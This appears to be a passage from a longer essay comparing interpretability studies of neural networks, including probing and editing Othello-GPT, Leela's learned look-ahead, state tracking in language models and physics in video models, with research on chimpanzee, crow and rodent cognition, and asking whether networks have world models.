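Researchers who study animals usually have only behaviour as evidence. Anyone who has a network's weights can also read and change its activations. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and his co-workers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, one playing black and the other white. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are full, but working out the colour of each disc also requires tracking these changes.

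*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the research with a thought experiment. While you play Othello, a caller you can't see keeps announcing next moves, nearly all of them legal. You then find two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your board. Looking for the seeds is like probing. To test whether the caller uses them, you could swap one and listen for a change in the calls, which is like an activation intervention.

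### Reading the board and editing it

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and another on championship games. Each move was an arbitrary token, so the input did not show which squares were neighbours. The first network's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising whole games couldn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the experimenters removed from the training data every game that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games.

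They probed the network as follows:

1. Run it on part of a game and record the 512 activations that one layer computes at the latest move.
2. Work out the true board from the moves with an ordinary program.
3. Train a probe to predict from the activations whether each square is black, white or empty.
4. Test the probe on positions left out of its training.

Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while a two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. The experimenters also trained two-layer probes on a network with random weights, and these got about 26% wrong. The two-layer probe therefore couldn't work out the board accurately from an arbitrary scrambling of the moves. On the championship network, the lowest error was 9.4%, which fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that this network failed when they forced it away from its usual moves.

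For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked one square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as black instead of white. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers also receive information about the old board. Then they had the network generate its next move.

They scored the result by counting errors. If the edited board had nine legal moves, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. A network that ignored the edit would have made 2.68 errors on average, but the edited network made 0.12. It did just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board, since it can't have memorised what to do in positions that never occur.

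### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores the board in a simple form. It records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Earlier linear probes had looked for black and white instead, and their failure had seemed to show that the form was complicated. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for one that looked for black and white.

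The reason is a small piece of arithmetic. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour c, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. A one-layer learner had the same limitation on the matching task in the previous section. A two-layer probe can multiply m and t, so the 2022 probe computed a small part of the answer itself, but it didn't do the hard part, which was tracking which discs had changed owner.

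With a linear code, an experimenter can edit the board by adding a vector. Suppose black is about to move, and the third row of the board looks like this:

| | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | empty | yours | mine | mine | empty |
| After the edit | empty | yours | mine | yours | empty |

Before the edit, a disc on E3 would trap nothing in this row. If the disc on D3 belonged to the opponent, playing on E3 would trap it against C3, and the move would be legal.

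To keep the numbers small, pretend that the network has two activations instead of 512, with values (3, 1), and that the direction for "yours" at D3 is (−0.6, 0.8). The probe's score is

−0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = −1

and a negative score means "mine". The experimenter adds twice the direction to the activations:

(3, 1) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.6)

The score is now −0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 1, so the probe's output is "yours". If the network uses this code, E3 should become one of its likely moves.

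Nanda and colleagues made edits of this kind at every layer in 1,000 test cases. The network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 for predictions that ignored the edit. They also found a direction for discs that had just been flipped. Subtracting it changed the predicted moves in the expected way, though less reliably than the first kind of edit.

From about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, which does not fit the idea that it always computes the board before the moves. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, which suggests that it combines the board with shortcuts.

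The finding comes from more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### A board made of local rules

None of this explains how the network works out the board. A 2024 analysis argued that it does so with a bag of heuristics, and a note behind that analysis, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes one of them: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". ("Theirs" is another name for "yours". It is the next player's turn, so the discs of the player who has just moved count as "theirs".)

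This rule is often right, because a move to A4 frequently captures discs along that row. But it is wrong if all the discs from B4 onwards belong to the other player and the line ends at an empty square. The move then captures none of them and must have been legal because of another line, so other rules have to outweigh this one. The note proposes that the network builds its whole board by adding up many such rules, but leaves the proposal for others to check.

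Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules by trying to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree. Each prediction used the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of 2,048 neurons fairly well, with an R² above 0.7. Many of these neurons detect a particular pattern that makes a particular move legal.

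They then switched off the neurons for one pattern. For squares away from the centre, the legal move's probability fell below 1% of its previous value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but the network usually had some other way to find the move.

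The rules also explain only part of how the network tracks the board. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maar that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the board, and short local rules do not describe these circuits.

So finding a board inside Othello-GPT only moves the dispute to how the network computes that board. A sceptic can still say that the network has only heuristics, and that they happen to compute a board.

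The network's use of local rules is a weak objection to the claim that it has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's 2025 definition concerns what the activations contain and affect, and it allows any method of computing them. The network has only eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so the network cannot update the board one move at a time within a single pass. It has to combine evidence about many moves in parallel, and adding up local rules is a reasonable way to do that. A program written by a person would also check one line of squares at a time.

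A set of rules that led straight from the listed moves to the next move, with no shared representation of the board in between, would count against a world model. The edits to impossible boards are good evidence that such rules aren't the full account, because changing one square changed the network's predictions for the moves whose legality depended on it.

The local rules do matter for the stronger claim that a network understands Othello. A person who understands the game has one idea of trapping discs, which applies to any line on a board of any size. A network with separate rules for separate rows and diagonals may track the board almost perfectly without that idea. In Povinelli's terms, it could represent who owns each square without representing a higher-order relation that unites all cases of capture.

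### What a probe finds and what a network uses

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own learning. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 options, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its part-of-speech score minus its control-task score.

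| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the second could learn almost any labelling, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hanus and Call's arbitrary colour cue for chimpanzees served a similar purpose.

Some researchers find this control unnatural. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a task is a poor match for real language because its best solution is pure memorisation. The control is still a useful warning about powerful probes.

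Even a selective probe may be reading something that the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can achieve without the network. For Othello, the floor is a record of who placed each disc, ignoring all later captures. It is right about 80% of squares, so the old linear probe for black and white, at 74%, was worse than using no network at all. The probe's share of the possible improvement is

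(probe's accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

For the linear "mine" and "yours" probe, this is over 90%. Garg also rechecked Gurnee and Tegmark's maps. For places around the world, the spelling of their names gave an R² of 0.61, and adding the network's activations raised it a good deal. For places in New York City, spelling gave 0.33, and the best published probe reached only 0.36. That probe may have used little more than borough names and numbers.

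These checks still can't show that the network uses the information a probe reads. Activations often contain information that later layers don't use, much as a chimpanzee may see the colour of a bottle without using it to choose. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. They gave language models texts listing the contents of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then asked what one box contained.

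A probe could detect that the jar was no longer in Box 2 from the activations at the word "jar", and did so slightly more accurately from those at the number "2". Erasing the information at "jar" made the model list the jar again. The model did not use the information at "2", since erasing it there did not change what the model said about the jar.

### Looking ahead in chess

The Othello network represents the current board, and the chess program Leela Chess Zero may also represent future moves. Leela normally uses a separate procedure to search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines only the network that suggests moves, which processes a position once and immediately outputs its suggestions.

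"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect that choice before any piece has moved there.

The experimenters changed a detail of each position, such as one piece, in a way that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations for a single square with those from the altered one. Replacing the destination of the player's second move, such as h4, lowered the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88. Since

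e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.15

even odds become about 0.15 to 1, and a probability of 50% falls to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to about 37%.

A simple probe of Leela could also predict with 92% accuracy where the player's second move would land. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the accuracy was 15%.

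This is good evidence that Leela represents the consequences of its moves, but only for hard puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues did not show how the look-ahead works or whether Leela compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that Leela represents several lines and contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead (counting both players' moves). The results varied greatly between positions.

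For puzzles that Leela gets wrong, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have played the winning move if it had stopped at a middle layer, but its final output was a different move, usually a quieter one. The signs of look-ahead were still there. When they pushed the activations away from a preference for safe play, Leela found the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

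Leela found the checkmate internally but played another move, so anyone who saw only its moves would have concluded that it had missed the mate. Völter and Call suspected that apes that failed with a stick also understood more than their behavior showed, but they had to argue for this by comparing tasks. In Leela, the experimenters could find the right answer inside the network and reverse much of the processing that had displaced it.

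### Boxes and shuffled cups

Language models have a harder task than Othello-GPT because text can be about anything. In the beakers experiment that Andreas reported, probes detected only a modest record of what was where. The 2026 study of boxes examined how such a record forms in CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the model updates its record of all seven boxes as it reads or collects the relevant facts only when it reads which box the question is about. At the end of the text, probes on CodeLlama correctly identified whether a mentioned object was in the box asked about almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. They also found no sign that the model worked through the changes to one box in order.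 It seemed to gather them all at once.

To remove an object, the models attached something like a "removed" tag to the object, regardless of which box it was in. This method always worked in the original test, where no two boxes held the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues realized that it should fail if the text was slightly different, and wrote 300 examples of each kind. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out of their answer.

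| Change to the text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove the hat from Box 0", when the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| "Remove the pill from Box 0", when Box 3 also has a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Removing the peach and then putting it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag brought the object back in most failures of the first two kinds. Neilands and colleagues recommend this kind of signature testing for crows, but here the experimenters predicted the mistakes from the mechanism itself instead of having to guess how it worked.

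The larger model almost never made the third mistake, so it has more than the heuristic. Both models are also old and had to answer immediately. Today's leading models can write down the contents of each box as they go, so we can't infer much from these results about how well they would do.

Transformers can learn to track changes exactly. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports training language models to say where objects end up after a series of shuffles. Some learned to combine neighbouring shuffles into one, then combine the results in the same way. Three rounds of this reduce eight shuffles to four, then two, then one.

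Other networks began with a shortcut. They worked out whether the number of two-cup swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements. With three cups, that leaves three out of six. These networks then used a version of the pairing method to choose among the remaining arrangements, so each contained both a heuristic and a way of tracking the state.

### Physics in video models

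If any current network has learned about gravity from watching things fall, a video model is a likely candidate. Meta's V-JEPA and its successors learn by predicting their own activations for hidden or future parts of a video, rather than every pixel. Researchers test them much as psychologists test infants, by showing them a possible event and an impossible one. They use the model's prediction error as a measure of surprise.

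The original V-JEPA did badly by this measure. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the model's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in only 42.5% of 640 pairs about gravity. A version trained further on measurements of physical systems reached 46.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because a falling object is harder to predict from moment to moment than one that hangs in the air.

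A model's activations might contain information that its surprise doesn't reveal. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) therefore reports linear probes on a later model, V-JEPA2-G. The probes distinguished possible from impossible events 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified which of four visual styles a clip had 98% of the time.

A network's score can depend on the type of probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 was tested on possible and impossible events. It scored 41% with a linear probe, 57% with a probe that had a hidden layer, and 78% with one that could combine information across time. The highest score may mean that information about physics is spread over several moments, which a linear probe could miss. It may also mean that the most flexible probe learned part of the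 task itself. All the scores are multiples of 1/51, so the test set was probably tiny.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) used better controls on networks that watched simulated fluids. The main network learned to predict its own activations for later frames. One control network saw only single frames, so it could learn nothing about motion. Another saw sequences that followed made-up rules, which did not conserve the quantities that a real fluid conserves. Probes read fluid quantities at least as well from both controls as from the main network. The main network failed all three criteria set in advance, although it beat an untrained network on three of the quantities.

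So being able to read a physical quantity from a network is poor evidence that the network has learned physics. The clearest case of a network that represents gravitational force is still the restricted transformer from the orbit studies.

### Recording from animals

Neuroscientists were reading facts from animals' brains long before anyone probed a transformer. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place. Different place cells fire in different places, so researchers can estimate where the rat is by recording many of them, just as a probe reads the state of an Othello square from a network's activations. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the cells sometimes fire in the order they would if it were running down one of the arms, which resembles Leela's look-ahead.

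Animal research has a counterpart to activation intervention. In 2020 Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues trained mice to lick for a reward at one point on a virtual track. When they used light to stimulate the place cells for that point while a mouse was elsewhere, the mouse tended to lick where it was instead. For location, researchers can show that an animal behaves as if it has a map, read its position from its brain activity, and change its behaviour by changing that activity.

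Researchers have no comparable internal evidence about how apes or crows understand force, partly for practical and ethical reasons. Andreas Nieder's laboratory has recorded from single neurons in carrion crows, including some that respond to particular numbers of dots, but the trap experiments used New Caledonian crows, mostly caught in the wild. For chimpanzees, researchers would have to put electrodes into an animal's brain and record while it handled tools, and the US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting invasive research on chimpanzees in 2015.

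Even with better access, it would be hard to know what to look for. A researcher can move a rat around and see which neurons track its position. Gravity is the same wherever a chimpanzee goes, so a researcher can't look for neurons whose activity changes with it. Weight does vary, but so do its perceptible signs, such as the effort of lifting, and a neuron that tracked weight perfectly might be responding to one of these. In Garg's terms, the floor would have to include everything the animal can perceive, and nobody knows how high that floor is.

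A more informative experiment would train a decoder on an animal's brain activity as food approaches the hole in a trap-tube, then test it on two kinds of scene: ones that look different but where the food is also about to fall, such as when a weak branch is giving way under it, and ones that look like the trap but where the food is safe. If the decoder detected only the scenes where the food was about to fall, the brain would be treating different-looking cases of lost support alike. Researchers would then have to change that activity and see whether the animal changed its choice. Povinelli could still reply that the animal had learned from experience which sights come before a fall.

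## Where does the comparison with animals break down?

Unlike a chimpanzee, a language model that explains why food falls into a trap has probably read the explanation somewhere. However, an experimenter can retrain a network from scratch on different data, but can't raise the same chimpanzee twice. Differences like these affect how strong the same result is as evidence, and they don't all make the animal the better subject.

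### Shared ancestry

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor 6–8 million years ago. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued from this ancestry that when the two species behave alike, they probably do so for the same reason. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, uses the example of comforting the young, which both species do. Humans do it because they feel empathy. If the common ancestor did too, comforting out of empathy had to evolve only once. If chimpanzees do it for some other reason, an extra evolutionary change was needed. Biologists call the preference for the family tree with the fewest changes cladistic parsimony.

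Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, accepts the count but doubts that it makes the similarity probable. Finding a trait in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it, but the result may still be low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the common ancestor had some concept. Each species has a 90% chance of having it now if the ancestor did, and a 10% chance if the ancestor did not. Before anyone looks at either species, the chance that chimpanzees have the concept is

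0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The chance for humans is the same, and the chance that both species have it is

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

Once we know that humans have the concept, the chance that chimpanzees have it rises from 18% to 50% (0.09 / 0.18). But if the concept requires language, their common ancestor almost certainly lacked it, so finding it in humans is hardly any evidence about chimpanzees.

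Distantly related species can also evolve similar traits. Scrub-jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and cuttlefish seem to keep similar track of what they have eaten, although their lineages separated more than 550 million years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that both may have evolved this memory separately to cope with an unreliable food supply. A network solving the same problem as an animal might also end up with a similar ability. But this is a weaker reason to expect a similar mechanism. Birds, bats and insects all need fairly rigid wings to fly, but a bat's wing is supported by long fingers and an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton. The argument also requires the network and the animal to face the same problem, and predicting text is a different problem from getting food out of a tube.

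We share no ancestor with a network, so de Waal's reason for thinking that animals work as we do doesn't apply to it. That isn't a reason to think that the network works differently. Sober distinguishes a "razor of silence", which leaves a question open when there is no evidence either way, from a "razor of denial", which answers no in the same situation. He regards only the first as unproblematic.

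One sceptical argument, Morgan's own case for his Canon, also rests on assumptions about how faculties evolve, as Clatterbuck and Sober describe it. These assumptions need not hold for a network, because its designers choose what it learns and in what order. *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* (2016) argues that to call a model more parsimonious is to claim that it is more plausible given some background theory. For animals, that theory includes evolution. Anyone who prefers the simpler explanation of a network's behaviour needs a different reason, such as a known tendency in training.

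Povinelli's asymmetric dependency resembles Morgan's assumption that a higher faculty requires a lower one. But a language model trained only on text can describe at length the force that passes along a rope, though it has never perceived a rope. Either the model has no concept of force, or relations among words can play the role that Povinelli gives to relations among things as perceived.

### Learning from what people wrote

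Unlike a chimpanzee, a language model may well have been trained on *Folk Physics for Apes*. Its training data may also include papers about the trap-tube, with the correct answers and the control conditions. If someone asks it where to put the stick, it could repeat a published answer. Even when the problem is new, the training data contains thousands of human explanations of the principle. An ape that could explain gravity would refute Povinelli's thesis, but when a language model explains it, we learn at least that the model can reproduce human explanations, and we need other evidence to learn more.

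Failures, however, may count for more against a model than against an ape, because training gives the model so much help. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked the same question with "sphere" and "cube" in place of "ball" and "box", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten.

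Yildirim and Paul use this example to illustrate two kinds of knowledge. Someone with "worldly" knowledge answers using a model of how objects respond to forces. A system with "instrumental" knowledge infers the task from the text and gives answers that are usually good. GPT-4 may have treated the task as comparing how plausible the two phrases sounded, which works less well for phrases that are rarer in its training text. The example was a good test of transfer in 2023, but it would be less useful now because it has been in print for years and a newer model may have trained on it.

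Yildirim and Paul still think that predicting text could produce a world model. A network has too few weights to memorise all its training text, so it has to compress the text, and one way to do that is to represent the process that produced it. They admit that this involves "a leap of faith". Othello-GPT made it seem realistic to them, but that network was trained on more than a million games from a tiny world in which every square had its own token. The results for colour were much weaker, even though people often write about colours. One study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how language models represented pairs of colours and how similar those colours look to people. Yildirim and Paul expected models to end up with mostly instrumental knowledge and only some worldly knowledge.

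Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue in *LLMs don't know anything* that treating a language model as something that knows is a mistake from the start. A map does not know the way home, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. They think a language model is likewise a tool that people build for their own purposes, and that its answers are true or relevant only by people's standards.

That may be right about knowledge, but a tool can have a world model. Some robot vacuum cleaners, for example, track their position on a floor plan and use this representation of the room to decide where to go.

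Goddu and colleagues' other argument matters more here. They say that no amount of prediction can provide a grasp of making something happen, which people develop by acting and by watching others act. For example, someone who sees lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, over and over can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them, or what would make them stop. Hussain and colleagues ask people who call models "just" predictors to name the ability that is missing, and this argument does name one.

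They are right about the lights, because the colours alone contain no information about what would stop the lights. Text often does, because people write about what they did and what happened next. To predict how "When I drew the curtains, the lights on the wall" continues, a model has to use information about an intervention, even though somebody else drew the curtains. So the question is how well models can generalise from other people's reports of their actions, which experiments can test.

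### Chimpanzees with tokens

Salay thinks that much of the ability Povinelli credits to human brains comes from words. In one of her main examples, a 1997 study, Thompson, Oden and Boysen taught chimpanzees with no language training to associate one plastic token with pairs of identical things and another with pairs of different things. The chimpanzees could then match one pair to another. If the sample is AA and the options are BB and CD, an animal without tokens has to notice that the relation within AA is the same as the relation within BB. An animal with tokens can think of the "same" token for both AA and BB and the "different" token for CD, and then match the tokens, which takes only a first-order comparison.

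Salay thinks people do this too, using words instead of plastic. Few of us could do long multiplications in our heads, but we can solve them by writing digits in columns. In her example of a child called Sally, the higher-order capacity belongs to "Sally + her representation tools" rather than to Sally alone.

Penn and colleagues deny that language explains the difference between humans and other animals. They cite a man with brain damage who could neither produce nor understand sentences but could still reason about causes, and deaf children who invented their own sign languages. Salay replies that one patient is not much evidence, and that the children grew up around people who used words and gestures. The man had presumably learned to speak before his injury. If Salay's account is right, animals should get better at higher-order problems as they learn more symbols and more complex ones,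 which researchers could test.

If Salay is right about people, higher-order thinking comes from combining a first-order learner with a large stock of public symbols. That combination sounds a lot like a language model. But Salay does not think a network's internal patterns represent anything for the network itself. She compares them to a lever in a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball presses the lever, which flips a switch, but no part of the machine treats the lever as standing for a ball. In her view, symbols get their meaning from a community that uses them, and a creature must also be sentient to think with them. A reader could accept her claims about tokens and words and still reject these further conditions.

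### What mathematical proofs show

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that networks can reason abstractly. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. By 2026, models were producing computer-checked proofs of major conjectures.

Proofs like these use the abilities that Penn and colleagues say animals lack. To prove something about every function of a certain kind, a mathematician calls the function f, states the conditions it must satisfy, and assumes nothing else about it. Any function that meets those conditions can then take the place of f, as Mary can take John's place in "John loves Mary". Definitions build on other definitions, so relations hold among relations. The rules of inference apply whatever the symbols stand for, just as "taller than" is transitive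 whoever is being compared.

A model has to choose its steps well to find a long proof. If a proof had 100 steps with ten options at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, too many for the model to succeed by guessing until the checker accepts something, as a sceptic might suggest. OpenAI's Olympiad model also worked without tools or internet access, so it had no checker to tell it which guesses were right.

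This means a sceptic can't dismiss the idea that a network represents gravity by saying that networks cannot handle role-governed relations at all. It does not refute Povinelli, whose claim is about humans and other animals, and who had accepted, with Penn and Holyoak, that networks could have such abilities.

Proving theorems is much weaker evidence that a model understands the physical world than that it understands mathematics. If the sun's pull weakens with the square of distance, a planet that can't escape moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, to one side of the centre. If the pull grows in proportion to distance, like a spring's, the orbit is also an ellipse, but with the sun at its centre. A model could prove both results and still be unable to identify which one describes our solar system. It might also calculate how long a cup takes to reach the floor, yet fail to recognise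 that a cup is about to fall in a video of a kitchen.

People normally have both abilities. We handle ropes and stones for years before anyone teaches us about force, so Povinelli can describe human thinking as a reinterpretation of what we perceive. A language model might have abstract concepts such as force without reliably connecting them to objects, while Candy the chimpanzee might know a great deal about objects but have few such concepts. If so, a test of one ability would be misleading about the other.

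### Watching and intervening

A crow can find out what a stone does by dropping it, whereas most of a language model's training consists of predicting words that people wrote. Developers now also train models on tasks where the models act and see the results. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test how well language models predict the effects of changes.

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations expand, trade and fight. The models read reports of games in progress, then forecast what would happen next, inferred hidden facts such as which civilization was the most aggressive, and predicted what would change if someone edited the game, for example by altering a civilization's treasury. The experimenters found the right answers by continuing the saved game with and without the edit. They also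 made placebo edits that had little or no relevant effect.

They scored predictions of an edit's effects as

1 − (total error in the predicted changes) / (total size of the real changes)

If an edit adds 10 units, a model that predicts an increase of 10 scores 1, and one that predicts no change scores 0. A model that predicts an increase of 25 is off by 15, so it scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. A model can therefore score lower by overestimating the effect of an edit than by predicting no change.

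The table shows some of the results. Zero means doing no better than extrapolating the trend (for forecasts), guessing (for traits and direction), or predicting no effect (for size). In the comparison with placebos, zero means reacting as strongly to them as to real edits.

| System | Forecasts of quantities | Hidden traits | Direction of effects | Size of effects | Telling real edits from placebos |
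|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

GLM-5.3 forecast quantities better than the other ten models, but it ranked the civilizations' traits no better than chance. Ten of the eleven models beat chance at predicting the direction of an effect, but in this setting all eleven would have estimated its size more accurately by predicting no effect. Even when a model got the direction right, it predicted more than twice the real effect in 17–35% of cases.

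This fits Goddu and colleagues' point that predicting what comes next is different from knowing what would change it. But the models had some causal knowledge, since they usually did better than chance on direction. Sol also improved greatly, without playing the game itself, when given a manual that described the game's rules and patterns from 447 other games. Reading can therefore supply some of what Goddu and colleagues say comes from acting. The experimenters did not test people, who might also overreact when told that a treasury has changed.

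*WORLD AGENT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on keeping a simulated world running. In one task, a model reads a story in instalments and uses software tools to make each event happen in the world. Suppose a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. A model might leave the gate open at the end, as the story requires, without the courier ever handing over the card. The benchmark therefore scores separately whether the events happened and whether they happened in the right causal and temporal relations.

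Causal relations were the weakest component for every model only at the hardest level, where the models got a map and had to build everything else. Chen and colleagues omit this restriction in their summary. At the middle level, seven of the eight models had more trouble constructing the abilities that objects and characters needed than causal relations. On average, the models satisfied 68% of the causal requirements at the easiest level and 36% at the hardest. A language model judged which events had occurred, so some of these scores may be wrong.

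In a second task, models predicted how a world would change, and a program compared their predictions with what happened. The score, called F1, combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. Models given the written rules scored between 0.24 and 0.72. With only brief descriptions of the situation, they scored between 0.03 and 0.15. They could often tell which rules would apply, but not what values would result. When they could control a character and see the true result after each action, still without the full rules, they scored between 0.16 and 0.53.

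The models got the true state of the world after every action, so they had less far to predict. Their results therefore don't show that acting taught them how the world works. When Chen and colleagues asked for a prediction 48 time units ahead, every model scored below 0.25. A better test of whether acting helps would compare each model with a copy that reads the same actions and results but doesn't choose the actions. If the model that chose did better on new predictions, choosing the actions would have made a difference.

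Neither benchmark included the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores themselves may soon be out of date.

### Giving the subject a different past

An experimenter can vary a network's whole past as well as the test apparatus, but nobody can find out how Povinelli and Henley's chimpanzees would have done if they hadn't played with ropes every day. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that to identify the mental states behind an action, researchers have to determine what the animal would have done "if its circumstances had been different". The Stanford Encyclopedia gives this requirement as a reason for laboratory experiments.

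Imagine a small network that controls an arm in a simulated world. The experimenters want to know whether it will avoid the hole in a trap-tube because it has learned something general about support. They could proceed like this:

1. Create six kinds of scene in which things lose their support, such as a ball rolling off a table, a branch breaking or a hand letting go. Leave out tubes and holes.
2. Train a copy of the same untrained network on every possible selection of these kinds, from none to all six. This gives 2⁶ = 64 different pasts. Keep the rest of the training the same.
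3. Repeat this with ten sets of random starting weights, for a total of 640 networks.
4. Show each network a trap-tube and record its choice. Then restore its earlier state, move the food and the hole, and test it again, so that every trial is its first.

If passing depends on resembling one kind of scene, such as the edge of the table, only the networks that saw that kind should pass. If the networks learn what the scenes have in common, passing should depend much more on how many kinds they saw than on which ones. Restoring the network after each trial also addresses Povinelli and Henley's objection that an ape may learn a lot from a single failure.

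A sceptic could reply that all six kinds share something visible, such as empty space under the object. The experimenters could test this by training new networks in a world with glass shelves, where things often rest above what looks like empty space, and seeing whether these networks still pass. The sceptic might always be able to suggest another visible feature, but the experimenters could test that too. Doing the same with apes would mean raising 640 of them from birth, most of them in a place where some things never fall, so researchers instead argue about what the apes might have seen or what their ancestors evolved to notice.

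The method is hard to apply to a leading language model, because training one even once is extremely expensive and nobody could remove every trace of gravity from its training text. A more modest version would be to train two copies of a smaller model, one without any text about trap-tubes and similar tests, and compare their answers. This would show how much the published accounts had helped, though only for a model of that size.

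### Who took the test?

In an experiment on an ape, the subject is rarely in doubt. It is less clear with a language model, because the same weights can produce very different results depending on the prompt, any notes the model can consult and the programs it can run. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 28 alone and 51 with the manual and tools on CivWorldBench's overall index, where 100 is the estimated ceiling.

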